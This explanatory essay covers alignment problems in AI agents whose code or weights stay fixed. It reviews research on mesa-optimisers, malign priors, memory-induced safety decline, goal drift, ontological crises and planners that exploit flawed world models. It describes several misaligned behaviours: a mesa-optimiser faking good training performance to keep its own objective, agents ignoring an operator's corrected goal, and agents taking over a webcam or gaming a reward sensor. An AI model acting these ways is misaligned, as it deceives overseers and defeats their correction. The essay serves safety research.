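The greenhouse rules search for the setting with the highest score, and the learning procedure that produced them was searching for rules that work. Arbital uses the term *optimization daemon* for an optimiser that arises inside something that another process is optimising very hard. The usual example is natural selection, which favoured genes that made more copies of themselves and eventually produced people, who make their own plans and use contraception even though it means passing on fewer copies of their genes.

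In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the current term, *mesa-optimiser*, for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on some objective. They call the training process the *base optimiser*. The model's objective may differ from the one used in training, because training selects for results and many objectives can lead to the same results.

Suppose that in spring, three litres a day gives both the most fruit and the greenest leaves. A planner for yield and a planner for greenness then choose the same setting every day, and no amount of spring data can distinguish them. In August, a fourth litre makes the leaves greener but splits the fruit, so the two planners choose different settings and the controller's behaviour depends on which one it learned.

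Freezing a network's weights after training prevents a new mesa-optimiser from forming in the weights but preserves any already there. If the agent's memory can hold rules, another could still form there later. A mesa-optimiser that understood its situation might perform well in training to keep its objective, for the same reason that a realistic agent resists correction.

Hubinger and colleagues described this as a risk that training might create, not something they had observed. A network can also perform well by combining many rules of thumb, without searching for anything. Knowing that its weights are frozen doesn't help the builder determine which kind of network she has.

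### A civilisation inside a predictor

In 2016, Paul Christiano described a stranger version involving AIXI, whose hypotheses include computable universes with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. Suppose the inhabitants of one such universe realise that an agent elsewhere might use a prior like AIXI's, and that it would treat some easily described feature of their universe as a forecast of its own observations. They could simulate the agent's world and forecast it correctly for years, so that the agent, which uses Bayes' rule throughout, gives more weight to the hypothesis that describes their universe. They could then make one false forecast when the agent is about to make an important decision.

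The danger depends on how much weight this hypothesis has. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to write down, most of which specify the laws of our universe and the location of the agent's sensors in it. If the civilisation's hypothesis takes 990 bits, it starts with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight as the honest one. If it takes 1,010 bits, the honest hypothesis starts with 1,024 times as much weight instead. Christiano argued that the civilisation's hypothesis might well take fewer bits, because its inhabitants could narrow the search for the agent by concentrating on agents that use such priors for important decisions. The honest hypothesis has to locate its agent among everything else in the universe. The dogmatic prior needed a designer to choose an odd programming language, but Christiano's argument is meant to apply to natural ones too.

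A prior is *malign* if hostile hypotheses of this kind control its important forecasts, and several replies try to show that such a prior wouldn't be. One uses the ceiling on total prediction error. If only the two hypotheses matter and the civilisation has 1,024 times the weight, the ceiling is ln 1,025, or about 6.9 nats. Suppose the honest hypothesis is certain of what will happen and the civilisation gives that outcome a probability of zero. The error in the agent's forecast is then about 6.9 nats, so a single lie reaches the ceiling, and the civilisation loses all its weight. But that one lie may already have led the controller to do something that kills the crop.

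The inhabitants would also have practical problems. AIXI has unlimited computing power to evaluate its hypotheses, but the inhabitants would have to simulate the agent's world with their own resources. They would have to guess which programming language the agent's prior uses, and rival groups might want to tell the agent different lies. A prior that penalises long running times would make the scheme less likely, but it would also penalise an accurate simulation of our own universe.

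A more practical reply is that the agent could ask for help whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda described a learner that imitates a person and hands control back to that person in such cases. This works against the civilisation only if the honest hypothesis is among the leading ones and somebody is available to answer.

It is hard to say who is right, because nobody can compute the lengths of the two programs. No one can build AIXI either, and a network trained on data doesn't weigh every possible universe. The argument is therefore weak as a forecast about real machines, but it does show that using Bayes' rule correctly doesn't prevent a predictor from containing something with goals of its own.

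### Frozen models with growing memories

Since 2025, researchers have measured how much an agent's memory can change its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. They usually compare the same model with and without what it has stored. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent's output as π_θ([*x*; *M*(*x*)]), where θ is the weights, *x* is the task, and *M*, the only part that changes as the agent learns, gives the experience *M*(*x*) that the agent retrieves for that task.

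Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change by retraining their weights, adding to their memory, acquiring tools or reorganising their workflow. Their first experiment on memory used SE-Agent, a system that writes software and summarises its past attempts as strategies for later ones. They ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, then tested how it responded to requests for harmful code.

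None of the programming problems required the agent to do harm. Without the memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6%. With its stored strategies in the context window, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%. For the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor produced working code.

Their second experiment used 40 short scenarios from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one, a medical agent whose record favoured reassurance told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the seven models ever did. This comparison isolates the effect of the records, but Shao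 and colleagues wrote them to contain a tempting pattern, so the 60% figure measures how easily a bad memory can mislead a model rather than how often agents acquire one.

In a smaller test, the agent built up its own record over 100 simulated conversations with customers. It behaved safely until about the sixtieth, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then associated refunds with high ratings.

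In the same paper, models retrained on data they had generated themselves also became less safe, but gradually, over 200 training steps. Retraining changes a model's weights, so these results aren't evidence about frozen agents.

Models often perform worse when their prompts get longer, whatever the extra text contains, so length alone might explain the results of the memory experiments. Zhao and colleagues tested this with agents that collected experience only from harmless tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the researchers replaced the experience with an equal amount of additional description in the instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out on BrowserART, a test of agents that operate a web browser.

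| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase. On a test with household robots, the average for the same five models rose from 23% to 30% with memory but stayed at 23% with longer instructions. BrowserART has only 100 requests, so the change for Claude is only five requests and could be chance. But in a related experiment where the memory was fixed before testing, the rate rose for all seven models on all three tests, which would be very unlikely if memory had no effect.

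The researchers read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out an ordinary task, such as opening a container and putting something in it. The store contained many examples of finishing a task and none of declining one. Retrieving more of these harmless entries at once made the agents less safe.

These experiments support a modest version of the interpreter argument. An agent's stored content can undo much of the caution its developers trained into it, even though its weights haven't changed. But the stored entries were simple habits and associations, and none of the experiments found a stored program that searched for a goal of its own.

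### Drift during a single task

A frozen agent's goal can also lose influence over its behavior within one long session. The greenhouse controller's utility function is part of its fixed code, but a language-model agent usually gets its goal as a sentence at the start of its prompt. Everything that happens afterwards is added to the same context window and may weaken that sentence's effect.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. A system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and no investment served both goals. Their main drift score is the share of its budget the agent puts into the right stocks without opposing pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

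In the harder tests, the agent first pursued the opposite goal as a temporary step, then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones.

To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the other messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically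 significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, and had each newer model take over with that history in its context window. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift in every version of the test.

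In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, as an operator might to correct a mistake. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. As far as anyone knows, none of these models was defending its goal by the calculation that a realistic agent makes, but the difference might not matter to an operator whose correction was ignored.

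The effect depends heavily on the task. When Menon and colleagues moved the takeover test to a simulated emergency room, where agents had to sort a queue of patients, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. They suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a fund. They ran each version only five or ten times, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

### Filtering and erasing what an agent learns

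An operator can read a text memory, unlike a change to a network's weights, and several of these systems already control what goes into it. *Live-Evo* (2026) describes an agent that drafts a new memory after doing badly on a task, repeats the task with it, and keeps the memory only if the score improves by a statistically significant amount. This filter tests whether a memory improves results, whereas the database of valid reasoning methods would have tested its form. The filter would remove useless entries, but if the score were a customer's rating, the memory "offer a refund" would pass easily.

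Developers can also adjust the content of the memory. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refused requests made agents safer, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

A memory entry that is harmless for one model may harm another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites work in which a model performed worse with another model's memory than with no memory, because the entries contained shortcuts that suited only the other model. An operator who upgrades the model therefore has to retest the old memory.

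Xu and colleagues point out the further risk that, if an agent saves notes automatically, a hostile instruction hidden in a web page can enter its memory and influence every later session. But they also count people's ability to inspect and delete external memory as an advantage. When the weights haven't changed, erasing the whole memory restores the agent that its developers originally tested. This also erases everything useful the agent learned, so an operator will want to find the bad entry instead. That entry can be hard to recognize, because it may look like a success, as it did in the refund case.

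## Keeping a fixed goal attached to a changing world model

Erasing an agent's memory won't fix a problem in how its goal connects to what it has learned. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes as the world model describes them, and learning can change those descriptions.

Suppose the greenhouse controller's world model starts as a list of objects, some labelled "fruit", each with a colour and a weight. The utility function adds up the weights of the red fruit. By July the inference rule has replaced this model with one that predicts the sensor readings better by modelling the flow of water and sugar through each plant. The new model has no separate objects labelled "fruit", so the utility function has nothing to add up and gives every plan a score of 0. The planner then has no basis for choosing between tap settings, even though the greenhouse is full of tomatoes and the code is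 unchanged.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. An agent whose ontology never changed would avoid it, but de Blanc thinks such an agent wouldn't be very powerful.

### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's standard example is an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems to have an exact definition, which is to maximize the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives this agent unlimited computing power, on a computer that the rest of the universe can't interfere with, to remove most other difficulties.

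In one thought experiment, programmers who know chemistry but not nuclear physics build a variant of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms with no smaller parts. Each atom has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms. The agent simulates each possible universe and uses a fixed rule to work out what its webcam would show there. It then updates the probabilities of these universes by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected count. If the real universe were made of classical atoms, the agent would make diamonds.

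In our universe, the agent eventually sees the results of experiments on atomic nuclei. Its programmers would like it to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along and to keep making diamond, but it can't draw that conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains a proton. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the data is an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent concludes that this computer exists and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital acknowledges that it isn't obvious what the agent would then do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

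Adding nuclear universes to the hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function stays the same. Suppose the agent gives them a total probability of 1 − *p*. They contain no type-6 atoms, so the utility function returns the same constant *c* in all of them, whatever the agent does. The expected utility of an action *a* is

(1 − *p*)*c* + *p* · *D*(*a*),

where *D*(*a*) is the expected amount of diamond in the universes that still have fundamental atoms. The first term is the same for every action, so only *D*(*a*) affects the choice, however small *p* is. Even if *p* is one in a billion, a plan that turns a real mountain into diamond loses to a plan that makes none here but might add a gram outside the imagined simulation. An agent that considers nuclear universes impossible therefore behaves exactly like one that believes in them but doesn't care what happens there.

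### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital distinguishes two kinds of ignorance that can leave a goal unattached to the agent's world model. If the goal is about diamonds, an *unknown substrate* means the programmers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. An *unknown representation* means they don't know how to find diamonds in the agent's model, even if they know exactly what diamonds are.

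An agent's hypotheses can be too narrow to include the true universe, or too general for its programmers to locate the goal in them, and fixing one problem can cause the other. Ordinary AIXI considers every computable environment, so it can accept nuclear physics. But its hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and the programmers know the meaning only of their outputs, such as the predicted bits from the webcam. Even if a hypothesis contained a perfect model of every atom, the programmers would have no general rule for counting the diamonds in it. Restricting the hypotheses to lists of atoms makes carbon easy to find but excludes the true universe.

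New physics is a dramatic cause of the problem, but probably a late one. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, using wings to design an aeroplane and atoms to do chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new particles, and that change could disconnect the utility function just as thoroughly. The greenhouse controller, for example, had this problem because its new model no longer listed tomatoes, even though it had learned nothing strange about them.

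A critic in the comments under the article calls the problem an artefact of the toy example. The critic argues that hand-coding a world model and pointing to the diamonds in it seems unlikely to work anyway. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what a "programmer" is, the critic adds, could use the same procedure to recognise programmers under a new physical theory. The critic reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently raised the same objection.

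This seems right about hand-written definitions, but it relies heavily on the learned concept keeping its meaning in situations unlike any the agent learned from. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but if its definition of a programmer also refers to classical atoms, it may be unable to find them.

### Translating the utility function

The crisis would end if the agent could convert its old utility function into one for its new model. De Blanc worked out a way to do this for very small models with a finite list of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, *A*, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

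When the agent replaces an old model with a new one, it looks for a function that assigns each new state a set of probabilities over old states. Each new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a function φ⁻¹ that goes in the other direction, though it need not be an exact inverse, and requires each model to be able to simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the translated state should also give the right sensor readings:

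φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ ≈ *T*₁ˣ and *A*₀φ ≈ *A*₁.

The same should hold with the two models swapped. A program then searches for the pair of functions with the smallest total error, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the best translation from ten runs of the search, with small probabilities rounded to zero. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the second of the four old squares.

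| New square | Matching old square | Utility for "right end" | Utility for "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The ends match because only they produce the end readings, and their neighbours match because each is one step from an end. The new middle square has no counterpart, so it gets half the utility of each old middle square. Under the original goal, the agent should still walk to the right end, as most people would expect.

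This method would suit a non-self-modifying agent. De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function to all of them before switching the agent on. Learning would then only move the agent between models that already had utilities. But he calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. Even in the corridor, the search stopped at several inferior solutions. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

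A perfect translation may still leave out something people care about, because φ can only return states that the old model had. Suppose the old greenhouse model has one state for "ripe", and the new one distinguishes ripe fruit with flavour from ripe fruit without. Both may behave like the old "ripe", so both get full utility, even though the grower prefers one to the other. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition doesn't settle whether it counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which people can't answer just by learning more about brains.

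### Concepts that survive a change of model

De Blanc's method searches for the best available match, which may be a poor one. The 2025 paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* sets a stricter standard by defining a translation as a linear map that leaves the resulting evaluations exactly unchanged. It would help to know in advance which concepts translate reliably.

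Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a result about this. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Suppose the observations come from two benches at opposite ends of the greenhouse, planted from one packet of seed, and Alice's model has a hidden variable for the variety. Her variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

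- *Mediation*: once she knows the variety, nothing else about one bench helps her predict the other.
- *Redundancy*: she can work out the variety from either bench alone.

If both hold, and Bob's hidden variables fully explain why the benches resemble each other, then those variables must also determine the variety. The variety is information the benches share, and Bob's variables must contain all such information.

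The converse also holds. Bob could use a complete record of either bench as his hidden variable, since either record would account for everything the benches have in common. So if Alice wants a concept that every possible Bob shares, she must be able to read it from each bench separately.

The theorems tolerate small errors in both conditions. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even an approximate one. The two models also have to make the same predictions about the relevant observations. An atomic and a nuclear model might make the same predictions about chemistry but different ones about radioactivity, so "carbon" might carry over based on the chemistry alone. The theorem shows that Bob's model contains the information, but a programmer would still have to find it.

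### Goals defined on sensor readings

A goal that refers only to the agent's inputs never needs translating into a new world model. The controller may replace its whole model of the greenhouse, but the scale under the harvest crate still sends it a number. AIXI has this kind of goal, since it maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel.

De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people want changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for them. If the utility function is the reading on the scale, then running a hose into a crate with 40 kilograms of tomatoes raises the score. A controller that operates only taps and lamps has few ways to exploit this, though it might learn to water heavily just before each weighing. A more capable agent has more options. According to Arbital, an agent that wants pictures of diamonds can be expected to build something that takes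 over its webcam and shows it such pictures. This could happen even if its predictions were flawless and its utility function never changed.

A compromise is to define the goal as whatever causes the readings. The programmers show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and tell it to maximise the things that caused them. This requires hypotheses with identifiable causes, which arbitrary programs don't provide. Arbital suggests restricting the agent to a language of causal models, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent how variables influence one another over time. The hope is that the best model in this language would contain a recognisable category for diamonds, even if the programmers couldn't predict its number in the model's list of categories.

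The difficulty might come back in another form, because the simplest network could be one that simulates an unreadable program. "The cause of the picture" is also ambiguous, since the causes of a picture of a ripe tomato include the tomato, a lamp, a lens and a grower who pressed a button.

### How much known algorithms help

According to Arbital, ontology identification should be easier for a KANSI agent because it might have a known representation that wouldn't change suddenly. The programmers could then keep the goal attached to the world model by hand if they could read the model's updates fast enough, or if most updates left some levels of description intact.

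This works for the original greenhouse controller because its builder wrote the labels "thirsty" and "needs little water", and learning changes only the probabilities attached to them. It would also work for a larger model if people named every variable and learning couldn't reassign the names.

A neural network gives much weaker support. Its training code specifies how many numbers each layer contains and how to adjust the weights, but not what any of the numbers will stand for. Two training runs that start from different random weights may represent "ripe" in different parts of the network, or spread it over thousands of numbers in different ways. In both cases the programmers would know the algorithm perfectly but would still have to discover the representation by experiment.

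With fixed algorithms, the results of those experiments stay valid longer if the weights are frozen too. A frozen network will encode the same picture in the same way next year, so a researcher who has found where it encodes ripeness can keep relying on that finding, but only for the kinds of picture she tested. If training continues, the encoding can drift, and she has to keep checking.

### What researchers can read out of networks

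The usual tool is a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact, such as an object's position, from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In earlier work, researchers used probes to recover the board state from a network trained only to predict moves in the game Othello.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights, text maps of mazes and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. By applying probes to its activations, they recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several steps long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The activations held more information about the layout and the longer plan before the model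 reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards.

Keys the agent didn't need also influenced its behaviour, though collecting them wasn't part of the stated goal. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key, it picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in matching mazes without the key.

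These results show that a trained network can contain concepts people recognise, but a utility function would need much more than Arghal and colleagues found. They knew what they were looking for and could label the true position of everything in the maze, but nobody can supply true labels for an ontology the agent has just invented. A coarse map is also a poor basis for a score that a planner will try to maximise. Finding where the network represents the goal square also doesn't show what makes the agent go there. Arghal and colleagues say there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such agents.

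*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports more pessimistic findings from an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. The experiment tested whether a classifier could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks to give a reliable result, the classifier did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

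The result is probably less damaging than it looks, because raw weights are unusually hard to interpret. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does, so a layer of ten units has over 3.6 million equivalent orderings. A probe avoids much of this difficulty because it works on the activations of a single network with known inputs. But the experiment still counts against the hope that a builder could read an unfamiliar network's goal directly from its weights.

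### A hard-wired goal module

Some designers keep the goal in a separate module that learning can't change. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed such an architecture in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an immutable *intrinsic cost* module that computes the agent's immediate discomfort, for instance from damage or from breaking a built-in rule. A trainable *critic* predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, and the agent tries to keep that cost low over the long run. LeCun made the intrinsic cost module immutable to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting.

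But the module's input is the state of the world as the perception module or the world model represents it, and those parts learn. Suppose perception reduces each picture of the greenhouse to 100 numbers, and the sixth happens to rise with the amount of red fruit. The builder wires the module to reward a high sixth number. After another month of training, the sixth number tracks the brightness of the lamps instead, and other numbers track the fruit. The unchanged module now rewards brighter lamps, so the controller turns them up.

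The builder could freeze perception as well, but that would stop the agent from learning better ways to describe what it senses. She could retrain the module whenever perception changes, but then the module would no longer be immutable. Or she could connect the module directly to a sensor such as a battery gauge, but then the goal would again be about sensor readings.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) asks how anyone would hard-wire a concern for people. LeCun mentions drives such as enjoying human company but gives no procedure. Byrnes supposes that workers would score video frames on questions such as whether nearby people are happy, and that engineers would train a classifier on the scores, freeze it and install it in the module. The classifier might then give excellent scores to a scene of people strapped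 into beds on a heroin drip, thanking the machine.

Byrnes's deeper objection is that the agent itself searches for the classifier's mistakes. An agent that enjoys films of happy people might edit the films and discover textures that score higher than any real person. In the greenhouse, a frozen classifier that learned "ripe" from photographs under white light might give a high score to pale green fruit under red lamps, and the controller can choose the lamp colour. The critic adds further errors because it must estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the agent has tried. Freezing the classifier makes its mistakes permanent, whereas further learning might correct them.

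Byrnes doesn't think the problem is insoluble, since most people have kind impulses and some mechanism must produce them. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's architecture that might meet Byrnes's objections.

### Finding the goal again after every change

Instead of attaching a fixed goal to the world model, a designer could fix a procedure that looks for the goal there. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes this for an agent with a learned world model and a hard-coded search over actions. The agent's goal is to satisfy the preferences of one person, the operator, and the procedure has four steps:

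1. Train the world model only to predict observations.
2. Search the model for agents, identify the operator among them, and estimate her policy.
3. Work out which utility functions would best explain that policy.
4. Give the result to the search, which looks for actions that score well on it.

The third step favours utility functions that are simple and that the operator serves well. In the basic version, a utility function *K* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ divided by the probability that a random policy would do better on it than she does. Suppose "she wants sweet tomatoes" takes 12 bits, and one random policy in 2²⁰ would get sweeter ones. "She wants to use up water" takes 8 bits, but one random policy in four would use more. The weights are proportional to 2⁸ and 2⁻⁶, so the sweet tomatoes goal gets 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as much weight as the water goal.

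When the world model changes, the procedure runs again and expresses the operator's goal in the new terms, so nobody has to translate the old function. The procedure also uses everything the model has learned about people, so its estimate of what the operator wants should improve as the model does.

Most of this doesn't exist yet. Its inventors have tested the inference only on a very small example, and they don't know how to list the computations inside a neural world model, let alone recognise a person among them. The search for agents might find a chess program or natural selection, either of which could look more capable than the operator and have a simpler goal. If people don't pursue anything much like a utility function, the procedure may return a simple one that the operator would reject. An unfamiliar ontology could also bias the procedure towards goals that are short to write in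 the model's terms but strange to the operator.

The three researchers recorded how their views had changed by the end of the project. One had come to think the main problem was that learned parts of the system could develop aims of their own. Another now doubted that a hard-coded search would be powerful enough and expected the most capable systems to learn their planner along with everything else. The third had become more worried about choosing the right priors, especially the one that determines which utility functions count as simple.

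## Planning with a world model that is partly wrong

Even if an agent's goal refers to the right things, its planner can choose well only if the world model correctly predicts each plan's results. A fixed planner doesn't deteriorate, but it acts on any mistakes the model has learned. The harm from these mistakes depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how extensively it searches.

### How a small error grows

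The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong the predicted value of a policy can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, with a discount factor of γ. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in predicting a reward. Let ε_T be its largest *L1 transition error*, which is the sum, over all possible next states, of the difference between the model's probability and the true one. Then, as Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the gap between predicted and real value is at most

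ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

If the model predicts rewards perfectly, γ is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.01, the bound is 49.5. The most an agent can collect is 100, so an error of 0.01 at each step could make a prediction wrong by almost half the maximum.

An L1 error of 0.01 means that the model has moved 0.005 of the probability from some states to others, since the sum counts each shift twice. At worst, this shift makes the agent lose all its future reward, which is worth 100 when γ = 0.99, so the error at one step can reduce its expected return by 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495. The same error can occur at every step, and the discount weights add up to 100, which gives a bound of 49.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.45 out of a maximum of 10. Looking ten times as far ahead makes the bound 110 times as large.

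The lemma's bound is somewhat too high, because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Lobel and Parr correct this and get a bound of about 33, which they prove is the lowest possible. Suppose a greenhouse controller predicts that a crop will yield 1 every day forever, when in fact a disease has a 0.5% chance each day of killing it for good. The predicted value is 100 and the real value is about 67, so the error reaches the bound. The grower would find this error hard to detect, since there is a 61% chance that no disease appears in the first hundred days.

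An agent that uses the model to choose between policies can lose up to twice the bound for a single policy, because the model's value estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks. Doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives the limit that Tětek and colleagues found on the harm from belief errors in self-modifying agents.

The builder also rarely knows ε_T, the worst error in any state. She can measure only the average error on data like hers. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. If the controller's records come from a summer when it gave between one and three litres, the model's average error may be tiny even if its predictions for eight litres are badly wrong.

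### Why the planner finds the mistakes

The lemma would hold for a policy chosen at random. A planner instead picks the policy with the highest predicted score, which may be high because the policy is good or because the model overestimates it.

Suppose the controller compares 100 untried plans, each really worth 5, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the controller chooses the plan with the highest prediction, which will average about 7.5. With 10,000 plans, the highest prediction will average nearly 8.9, and the chosen plan will still be worth 5. Decision analysts call this overestimation the *optimizer's curse*.

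The curse can also lead to worse choices. Suppose the options also include a plan that the grower has used for years, which is worth 6 and which the model predicts exactly. One of the 100 untried plans will almost certainly have a predicted score above 6, so the controller will abandon the best plan it has. The search favours unfamiliar plans because the model makes its largest errors on them.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's fireballs

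Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration using a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. Then they trained a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this learned model. Training the controller there plays the same role as a planner's search.

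In the first experiments, the controller discovered two tricks that don't work in the real game. It could move in ways that kept the model's monsters from shooting, and if a fireball did begin to form, it could sometimes move so that the fireball vanished.

Ha and Schmidhuber could make the model's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature. The table shows average scores for the controllers they trained at each temperature.

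| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. That row therefore shows that the model was too wrong to learn from, and the vanishing fireballs are better evidence that controllers exploited the model's flaws. Extra randomness helped because it made tricks that depend on a precise flaw in the model less reliable.

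Somebody still had to choose the temperature, and the setting with the highest scores inside the model did worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best setting because they could test each controller there without risk.

### Fixed planners with learned models

Robotics researchers now build systems that closely match the design of a non-self-modifying agent. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta, describes a network that learned to represent video. The researchers froze this network and trained a second one to predict how each movement of a robot arm would change the representation, using less than 62 hours of footage of the arm.

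The planner is a short program that uses the *cross-entropy method*. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts with the model where each would lead, and keeps those whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It then samples new movements similar to these, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again.

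In two laboratories that were not in the model's training data, the arm reached a target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. Given pictures of intermediate stages, it picked up the cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with the box in 65%. These figures come from only ten trials per task in each laboratory.

The researchers protected the planner from the model's mistakes by limiting each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model had to infer from the picture which way "left" was, and could get this wrong if the robot's base was out of view.

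A stronger search can get around such precautions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied a planner that calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted result, then uses this to adjust all the actions. This is much faster than sampling, but the planner settled on actions that reached the goal in the model and failed in the simulator that stood in for the real world. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between model and simulator in the same maze test.

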